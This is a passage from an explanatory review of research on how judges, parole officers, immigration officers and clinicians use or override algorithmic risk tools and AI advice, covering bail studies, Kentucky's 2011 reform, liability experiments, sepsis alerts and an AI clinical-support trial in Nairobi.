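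Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, and found much the same pattern. When they weighted each type of misconduct by an estimate of its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so on the whole the judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness.

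The researchers then compared defendants of the same race, age group, level of education or seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge whose only difference from the algorithm was leniency to young people would have looked no worse than it when the comparison covered only young people. The researchers didn't group defendants by family circumstances, so these checks don't cover a judge who releases a high-risk mother because nobody else can look after her baby. But such cases would have to be very common to explain why most of the city's judges did worse than the algorithm.

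### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues separated judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm from the rest, to see how the two groups differed. The rest, the better group, include some judges whose results were uncertain. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

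The groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not use. The report each judge received also gave the defendant's address, any telephone number, details of the charge and any warnings from pretrial officers, for example about a threat to a victim. Judges in the worse group were less willing than the others to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings, which did predict misconduct.

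The worse group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Predictable misuse of the facts in the report accounted for about one point of that, and much of the rest appears to come from inconsistency. A model that imitated these judges' usual decisions did better than the judges themselves, as with the New York bail judges. Judges in the better group did better than a model of their own decisions, which is what we would expect if they were noticing facts that mattered in particular cases.

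The researchers could observe one source of inconsistency directly. Judges occasionally hear the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge usually granted that release, and such crimes are too rare for one case to reveal much about the next defendant. After hearing such a case, judges released unrelated defendants less often. Their release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and did not change significantly for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released barely changed, so the extra detentions don't seem to have caught riskier people. The better group of judges didn't react in this way. A judge's settled values can't explain such a temporary change in the threshold for release.

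Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require money bail. Those in the better group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and less on race. The researchers suggest teaching other judges to do the same, or adding the useful facts to the algorithm. If a court added those facts, the better judges would have less to contribute.

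Prediction may explain only part of the better judges' success. For defendants with the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely than other judges to require money bail, 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of these judges' success came from helping defendants behave better rather than from predicting who would behave well. That would still be a good reason to value these judges, but a court could perhaps get the same benefit by adding such conditions to an automatic rule.

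The setting also gave judges little chance to learn anything beyond the tool's inputs. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video link, and a prosecutor was almost never present. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers may have more useful contextual information, but they would also see more of the defendant's manner and appearance, which could make their decisions less consistent.

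### Leniency to the young in Virginia

Sentencing judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once, so it is harder to tell whether their overrides are mistakes. Virginia gives judges a risk score to help them identify non-violent offenders who could safely avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from them, most clearly by being lenient to young defendants. The study found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that if judges had followed the tool strictly, there would have been some benefits, but they would have treated young people more harshly.

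Young offenders tend to get high scores because they reoffend more often, but many judges think young offenders are less to blame for their crimes. A judge who takes that view might imprison a 45-year-old man with a 45% risk of reoffending and give probation to a 20-year-old with a 50% risk. A researcher who counted only new crimes would mistake the judge's values for an error.

Virginia's judges therefore resemble Judge C in the example, but their departures are more likely than the bail judges' to reflect values, because their leniency followed a stable pattern and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. That doesn't prove that every lenient sentence was right, or that the judges correctly estimated each young person's risk of reoffending. But youth raised a defendant's risk score and also made judges more lenient, so more accurate scores alone would not have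 resolved the disagreement.

### Judges who ignore the score

Some judges ignore a risk tool rather than override it. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing, and reported in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Several called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss argues that this was mainly because counties had different customs about background reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and judges received poor information about it, rather than because judges distrusted algorithms.

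If a judge hasn't looked at the score, her departures from it are not evidence that she knew better or rejected its values, because she would have made the same decisions without it. Researchers can check whether a judge uses the score by comparing her decisions with and without it, or by looking for a sudden change in her decisions at the point where the recommendation switches. The drop in release rates in the mid-Atlantic city shows that many judges there were using the tool, including those who used it badly.

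The pretrial officers who administer risk assessments can also override them, according to Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions and visited eight jurisdictions. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who follows an officer's advice might therefore appear to be using her own knowledge when she is relying on the officer's.

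### Parole officers in Georgia

Evidence from parole seems more favourable to discretion. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined people released from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. A tool scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision, which the parole officer could change. The study focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between levels, where a slightly different score would have changed the recommendation.

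| Officer's choice | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with a fall of 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points in rearrests, while more lenient overrides were associated with no detectable change. They conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from closer supervision and can relax supervision for others without increasing crime.

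That is possible, but a stricter override records the officer's opinion of the parolee and also changes how the officer treats him. Closer supervision might have reduced rearrests just as much among parolees chosen at random. If so, the officers had no special knowledge, and the lesson would be that the department should supervise more people closely.

Values may have played a part too. People whom officers chose for stricter supervision averaged more past arrests for violence than those for whom officers followed the tool (1.32 against 0.92), but fewer for drugs (1.26 against 1.89). The officers may have worried more about one violent crime than about several drug offences. Since the study counted any new arrest, a group with fewer past drug arrests might have had fewer new arrests even without extra supervision. The adjustments should remove some of this difference, but not the effect of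 anything missing from the records. The paper describes officers as randomly assigned to parolees, but its main estimates compare people by what their officers chose for them, which wasn't random.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation, which avoids that problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Decisions agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it. Accuracy didn't change significantly, whether measured by false positives (here, cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence on a signature bond) or false negatives. The judge also didn't become clearly better at choosing when to override the tool.

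The researchers also calculated the best and worst possible results of making the PSA's recommendations binding. Even in the best case, the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the judge. It tended to recommend cash bail where the judge gave a signature bond. The estimates were generally too uncertain to show which would have produced more false negatives.

Whether the judge or the PSA is better overall depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was preferable if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Under the threshold rule, a ratio of 1.78 means imposing cash bail only when the risk of a new offence is above 64%. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better, and the PSA alone was never clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. Many people would put the ratio well below 1.78. The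 estimates that Chouldechova cited put it below 0.4, and if they are right, the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the PSA is better.

The same method can test any other system that makes a recommendation from the recorded facts. The researchers gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, the PSA's inputs for each person and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 would also have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, overall and in every subgroup they examined, with no clear reduction in false negatives. Llama 3 is now an old model, and a newer one might weigh the same facts better, but it would still lack anything a lawyer had told the judge.

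Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best policy was to show the judge the PSA only when the scores for missing court and for new offences were both relatively high and the violence flag was "yes". That policy would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Prediction, cut-off or bail itself

The PSA's extra false positives could come from poor predictions or from a cut-off that was too low. A lower cut-off produces more false positives even when a tool ranks people well, but it should also produce fewer false negatives. Dane County's data show no clear fall in false negatives, which might mean that the PSA ranked people badly or that the range between the best and worst cases is too wide to reveal a modest fall. Llama 3's result could also reflect either its predictions or its cut-off, because the researchers asked it for a decision instead of a probability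 and didn't specify a cut-off.

The county's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives more reason to doubt the predictions. It covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Its results confirm that the tool changed decisions somewhat. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 58% received signature bonds without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less.

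These changes had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, which occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't sort people well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If the court kept the riskiest high scorers in jail throughout, the scores would look less informative than they were.

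The other explanation is that cash bail didn't change behaviour much. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way on either.

If that is right, Ben-Michael and colleagues' accuracy figures need careful interpretation. The researchers count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, but that person might pay the bail and offend anyway. A perfect prediction would then have led to a "correct" decision that did not prevent the offence. The fault would lie in the options available to the judge, not in the prediction or the cut-off.

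### How both results can be true

In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, the algorithm alone made more false positives than the judge and was never clearly better overall. The results differ partly because Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm with each judge at her own release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at the cut-off the county had adopted.

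Judge C, from the earlier example, detains 20 of her 100 defendants, and 20 of the 100 would offend if released. Suppose the tool's designers chose a cut-off that would detain 45.

| | Detained | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 20 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool, detaining as many as Judge C | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 45 | 31 | 6 | 37 |

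Angelova and colleagues' method compares the top two rows, which show that the judge was worse at predicting. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method compares the first and last rows. If both errors are equally bad, the judge does better, with 32 errors to the tool's 37. If a false negative is twice as bad, the tool does better, with a harm of 43 to the judge's 48, even though the defendants, the judge and the tool's ranking are the same.

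The places also used different tools. The city had built and tested its tool on its own defendants, and the scores predicted misconduct there almost as well as a modern machine-learning model. Dane County used a national tool that may have worked poorly locally. The decisions also differed, since Angelova and colleagues counted people who paid bail and went home as released. The Dane County results are averages that don't distinguish better judges from worse, so its court might have had an unusually good judge.

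Angelova and colleagues can't tell whether seeing the algorithm made judges' decisions better or worse, because every judge in the city had access to it. The Dane County trial did test the effect of giving a judge the tool, and found no clear effect on accuracy. It doesn't show whether the PSA would have outperformed the judge if both had imposed cash bail equally often. The PSA sorted defendants weakly, so it might still have done worse.

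If a court made its tool's recommendations binding because of the evidence on the mid-Atlantic judges, it would adopt the tool's cut-off as well as its ranking. In Dane County, that would have meant more needless cash bail. To benefit from a better ranking without adopting the cut-off, the court would first have to decide how many people it was willing to detain, and then check whether the tool chose them better than its judges did.

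## Whether a recommendation informs a decision or changes its incentives

A judge who is free to override a tool may still follow its advice for reasons that have nothing to do with the defendant. If she releases a man against the tool's advice and he commits a crime, reporters can ask why she ignored it. If the tool advised release, she can point to the advice. A recommendation that works like this changes the consequences she faces for a mistake, and so changes the level of risk at which she would detain someone, even if it gives her no information about the defendant's risk. Whoever wrote the recommendation has then taken over part of the judgement, although the judge still signs the order.

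A recommendation's effect on incentives is hard to separate from the effect of information, because courts usually adopt a score and a recommendation together. Kentucky adopted them at different times, so Albright could study the recommendation by itself.

### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous misdemeanour conviction added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail.

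On 8 June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, took effect. It recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls a lenient decision, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Officers calculated risk the same way as before. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation covered about 90% of cases, but before the law judges had been making lenient decisions in only 32%.

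If recommendations affected judges only by informing them, the new law should not have changed their decisions. A judge who has been told that a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation that applies to everyone at that level.

Albright's rival theory is that a recommendation makes some mistakes cheaper for the judge. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

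$$\Pr(\text{misconduct})\times c_m > \Pr(\text{detention})\times c_d$$

In the model, $c_m$ is the damage to the judge's reputation if someone she released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and $c_d$ is the damage if she detains someone who can't pay. Take a defendant with a 20% risk of misconduct and a 40% chance of staying in jail if she sets money bail. If $c_m$ is 3 and $c_d$ is 1, the expected damage is 0.6 if she releases him without money bail and 0.4 if she requires it, so she requires it. If the legislature's advice halves the blame for a bad release, $c_m$ falls to 1.5 and the expected damage from releasing him without money bail falls to 0.3. She now does so, although her estimate of his risk is still 20%.

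On this theory, lenient decisions should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Neither theory predicts any change for high-risk ones.

### How much the recommendation changed

Albright used records of about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. She excluded those offences because this requirement could have changed the mix of people who came before judges.

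She first compared trends and found that, after the law took effect, the rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. The rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants had started at 31%, so this was an increase of roughly 50%. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. The two groups' rates had moved in parallel before the law, but the records from that period cover less than three months, so this is a limited check.

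The 50% figure may reflect more than the recommendation's effect. Before June 2011, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of their call. The law then made it compulsory, so some judges may have been hearing the tool's prediction for the first time.

To deal with this, Albright compared defendants on either side of a cut-off. People with 13 and 14 points have almost the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 were recommended for lenient bail. They were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. Those two differences already existed before the law, so she subtracted the earlier gap in bail decisions from the later one. She did the same at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

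| Boundary | What differs across it after June 2011 | Gap in lenient bail before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The gap in the bottom row was 80% as large before the law as after it (7.9 divided by 9.9). It would have stayed the same if every judge had already been hearing the labels, so this suggests that judges had been using them in about 80% of cases. Part of the 6.2-point change in the top row could therefore come from the other 20% of cases, where judges were hearing the labels for the first time. The effect of the "high" label can be at most 8.1 points, because 80% of it can't exceed the earlier gap of 6.5. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, so the recommendation itself accounts for between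 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges were lenient with 16% of people who scored 14, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

That range allows for the unheard labels but not for sampling error, and the estimates from before the law are noisy. Albright's March 2024 draft put the effect for marginal cases at 50%.

Another check doesn't depend on the cut-offs. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero, so a judge could tell they were low-risk without the label. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which is hard to explain if recommendations only inform judges.

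### Whether blame is the reason

Albright's results count against the theory that recommendations work only by giving judges information about risk. She had no measure of how much criticism judges expected, so her evidence that recommendations also work by changing that expectation is anecdotal. Judges in New York City, for instance, said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

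Other explanations would also account for the rise in Kentucky. A judge may think she ought to respect a policy chosen by elected legislators, even if no one would blame her for departing from it. She may take the law as evidence that detention does more harm than she had realised. Or she may accept the default because overriding it takes effort, although in Kentucky it took only a few words on the telephone. In each case the recommendation changes her threshold, but only the blame theory implies that the effect should grow when the public is watching.

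Research on sentencing guidelines leaves the same question open. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who looked at cases where someone had miscalculated the guideline sentence. The incorrect recommendations, whether too high or too low, still affected the sentences judges gave. The judges could have been protecting themselves, or they could have believed the figure was the proper sentence for the offence.

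McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only judges' lenient mistakes become visible, so the selective labels problem affects judges' incentives as well as researchers' data. A judge who cares about her reputation will detain more people than she would if both kinds of mistake were equally visible. A recommendation to release can partly offset this by protecting her from some of the blame if the release turns out to be a mistake.

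### Whether the effect lasted

The Kentucky reform looks much less successful when measured by how many people were released. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the same law using more than a million criminal cases. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After accounting for differing regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

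Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others released almost none that way. The median judge released 37% without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

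A 15-point rise in lenient bail and a four-point rise in releases can both be correct, because many people pay their bail and go home. Dropping the requirement saves them money but doesn't change whether they are released. The two studies also cover different periods and cases, so the difference between the figures doesn't show exactly how many such people there are.

The changes wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits, and within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the reform. The blame theory does not easily explain this, because the recommendation was still law and its protection should have lasted, unless judges came to doubt that it would help them in a scandal. The decline would be easier to explain if judges had complied for a while because the policy was new. But Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, which makes the later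 years harder to interpret.

Stevenson and Doleac had suggested that risk scores could give judges "political cover" for leniency, but they concluded that in practice the cover was too weak to outweigh the pressure on elected judges to look tough. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the jail population fell steeply after a reform that included a risk tool. Governors appoint New Jersey's judges, and the governors at the time supported the reform. New Jersey changed many other things at once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

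Kentucky has also tried taking the decision away from judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. It cut the hours they spent in jail by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance. These defendants faced less serious charges than many of those in the earlier studies, but if fear of blame deters judges from releasing people, an automatic rule has the advantage that no judge has to approve the release.

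### When advice changes preferences

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) give a general model of a decision-maker whose beliefs and preferences both change when she receives a recommendation. An error hurts her more if she went against the recommendation than if she had received none.

The judge from the start of this reference thinks a missed offence is twice as bad as a wrongful detention, so her threshold for detention is 33%. If a missed offence is twice as bad again for her when the tool has recommended detention, her threshold for those defendants falls to 1/(1+4), or 20%. The tool puts one man's risk at 35% and recommends detaining him. His lawyer then shows that he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, and the judge lowers her estimate to 25%. She should release him by her own values, because 25% is below 33%,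 but she detains him because the recommendation has lowered her threshold to 20%.

The decision-maker had contextual information and used it correctly, but still made a decision she would have thought wrong without the advice. Training her to weigh the evidence better wouldn't help, because her estimate was already right. A researcher might nevertheless mistake this for automation bias.

In the model, the remedy is for the tool to make a recommendation only when its prediction is clearly high or clearly low. If the tool had put the man's risk at 80% and the news about the hospital had lowered it to 70%, the judge would have detained him with or without the advice, so the recommendation would have done no harm. When the prediction is near the threshold, the judge's own information is most likely to change which decision is right, and pressure to conform is most likely to stop her acting on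 it.

The model assumes that the decision-maker's own payoffs were right. If judges detain too many people because only mistaken releases are visible, pressure towards release could improve their decisions. Albright makes this point about cases where legislators and judges disagree on how bad each error is. Whether the pressure distorts or corrects the decision then depends on whose payoffs should govern it.

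### Immigration officers and judges facing election

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change in the opposite direction. Until 2017 its risk tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then altered the tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

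ICE's supervisors may help explain the fall. After the change, they became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation. An officer who departed from the recommendation therefore faced a more immediate check than a Kentucky judge, who only had to give a reason. Officers may also have stopped proposing releases they expected supervisors to overrule.

Albright notes that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so some officers may have detained more people because the tool now rated those people as riskier. The fall in releases reflects the whole redesign, and the effect of the recommendations can't be separated from that of the predictions.

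Elections change a judge's incentives without changing the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra compliance doesn't seem to have made the public noticeably safer.

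This is better evidence than anything from Kentucky that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, because judges who merely respected the policy would follow it equally in any month. But it doesn't show that judges wanted the tool's protection in particular. Judges tend to become harsher as elections approach, and a harsher judge will agree with more recommendations to detain even if she never looks at them. Recommendations to release can help distinguish the two explanations, because a judge trying to avoid blame should follow those more often too, while a judge who has become harsher should follow them less.

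### Doctors, patients and juries

Patients can sue their doctors, but American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so for them "liability" mostly means criticism or a lost election. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to see how anyone could let a person go once a system had labelled them high-risk.

Experiments with members of the public acting as jurors suggest such worries are reasonable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard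 care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on missed diagnoses. Participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had also missed it, they were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than if there had been no AI. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

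Disagreeing with the AI therefore put these radiologists at a disadvantage, and agreeing with it gave them little protection. That would push them to follow up whatever the AI flags. Suppose a radiologist treats a missed bleed as 19 times as bad as a needless scan, which gives her a threshold of 5%. If a flag on the record makes a miss twice as bad for her, her threshold falls to 1/39, or about 2.6%, and she orders scans she would otherwise think unjustified.

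Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses and other jurors, and many claims never reach a jury. For patients, the important question is whether doctors respond to the risk of being sued. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examined this in the American military health system, where active-duty personnel could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals but their families could. It found suggestive evidence that hospital spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. This concerns liability in general, so it doesn't show how much a doctor would change her practice because of an AI's advice.

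Software companies sometimes play down the influence of their recommendations. When Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, its developer replied that the recommendation was only one of many pieces of information doctors would use. Albright counters that Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, and the recommendations they received still changed their decisions.

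### Showing the score alone

If advice shifts part of the judgement to whoever wrote it, a court or hospital might show the prediction without a recommendation. The judge or doctor would still formally set the threshold, but this may not remove the pressure. The therapist in Albright's example was worried about a label, and the critics in Milwaukee cited a risk assessment. A juror can hold "the AI gave this a 70% chance of being cancer" against a radiologist even if the software made no recommendation.

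Kentucky's risk labels affected bail decisions separately from the law's recommendation. After June 2011, judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to be lenient with someone who scored just inside the low-risk band than with someone just outside it, although the law recommended lenient bail for both. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a judge who hears only "moderate" can't tell a score of 6 from a score of 13 and has to assume something in between. An exact probability would give her better information, and critics would have no boundary between bands to point to.

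Removing the recommendation also leaves existing incentives in place. A judge who fears only visible mistakes will set a low threshold for detention even when the risk score is accurate, and she will receive no advice to the contrary. Kentucky's legislators had a legitimate reason to counteract that incentive, and voters could remove them if they went too far. A company that sells software to a hospital has no such mandate to decide how many needless scans are acceptable to avoid one missed bleed.

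A hospital could instead reduce the penalty for disagreeing. Whenever a radiologist disagrees with the AI, it could record her reasons and the AI's error rate for that kind of finding, so that a jury would see both. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, information about error rates made participants more lenient. The radiologist could also use the error rate to judge how seriously to take the flag.

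## How far clinicians shape outcomes once AI is in routine use

Most trials that compare doctors with and without AI use written cases, simulated patients or old scans, so nobody's treatment depends on the answer. On a ward, the AI's output goes to a clinician who has other patients waiting, and it helps only if she acts on it in time. She can improve the outcome by correcting the AI's mistakes or worsen it by ignoring correct output. How much she can affect the outcome in either direction depends on how the hospital uses the software.

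| Use | What the AI produces | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | A warning that a patient may have sepsis | Confirm it, dismiss it or leave it unread |
| Treatment advice | Comments on her diagnosis and plan | Change the plan or keep it |
| Breast screening | A score that sets how many radiologists read the scan | Decide what the scan shows |
| Prescription renewals | A decision to renew or to refer the patient to a doctor | Approve each renewal at first, and later check a sample |

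### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is easier to treat early, so many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and sends an alert when someone seems to be at risk. The Epic Sepsis Model, which health systems around the world use, did worse in an independent study than its maker had claimed. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

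Of every 100 alerts, 88 were false alarms. Responding to all of them is still better than ignoring them all if missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as a needless response (88 divided by 12). Many doctors would accept that ratio. But the calculation holds only if doctors give the hundredth alert as much attention as the first. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model's failings. Counting the other 87% as overrides would be misleading, because a clinician who never opens an alert hasn't decided whether to follow it.

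The alerts were also less informative than they seemed. The same article gives a reported figure of 87% for how often the model identified high-risk patients. That fell to 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs in the record that clinicians were already worried. An alert based on those signs is not independent support for a doctor's suspicion, because it partly reflects that suspicion.

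The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors, has done better than Epic's model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes two years of data from five hospitals, in which TREWS produced 31,591 alerts and identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 73% of the alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. Of those evaluated, 38% were confirmed as sepsis, so an alert was much more likely to be worth opening than one from Epic's model. The two systems also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support, so TREWS's better design may not explain all of the gap.

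Patients seem to have benefited when clinicians responded quickly to alerts. The intensive-care review describes a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 patient encounters, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that patients got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

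But nobody randomised which alerts got a quick response. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would confirm the alert at once, and would probably have prescribed antibiotics without it. An alert about a patient with puzzling symptoms might wait for hours, and that patient might have done worse whatever the doctor did. The 3.3 points could therefore overstate the alerts' benefit, or understate it if clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients.

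Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care examined what happened after the alert. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but it does not show that they save lives.

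### Treatment advice in Kenyan clinics

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 helped physicians give better answers about how to manage written cases. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested whether similar help improves the care of real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients without a doctor. The tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer types her notes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell signals advice she can open or ignore, and a red pop-up marks a possible safety problem. She has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything.

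Researchers have studied the tool twice. In both cases they chose at random which clinicians had it.

| | Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Pressure to use the tool | Coaching and individual feedback | No added incentives |
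| Quality of care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Diagnoses and treatment plans more often appropriate |
| Patient outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% without the tool | Treatment failed for 2.2% within 14 days, against 2.0% without the tool |

Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. In the later study, the raw figures showed more failures with the tool, but the adjusted estimate was about five fewer per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. One likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups worked in different places. A single clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's.

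### How often the clinicians followed the advice

Penda could measure the tool's influence well because it also ran the software for clinicians who couldn't see its output, and recorded the alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference to what clinicians did.

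Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7%. Penda had also made the software faster and improved its instructions in the first month, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the coaching.

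Scoring clinicians on unresolved alerts changes their incentives as well as the information they have. A clinician who knows that a patient can't keep tablets down may be right to prescribe an injection. One clinician complained that the tool still showed a red alert in such cases, even when the notes mentioned the vomiting. Under Penda's scoring, leaving that alert red would count against the clinician.

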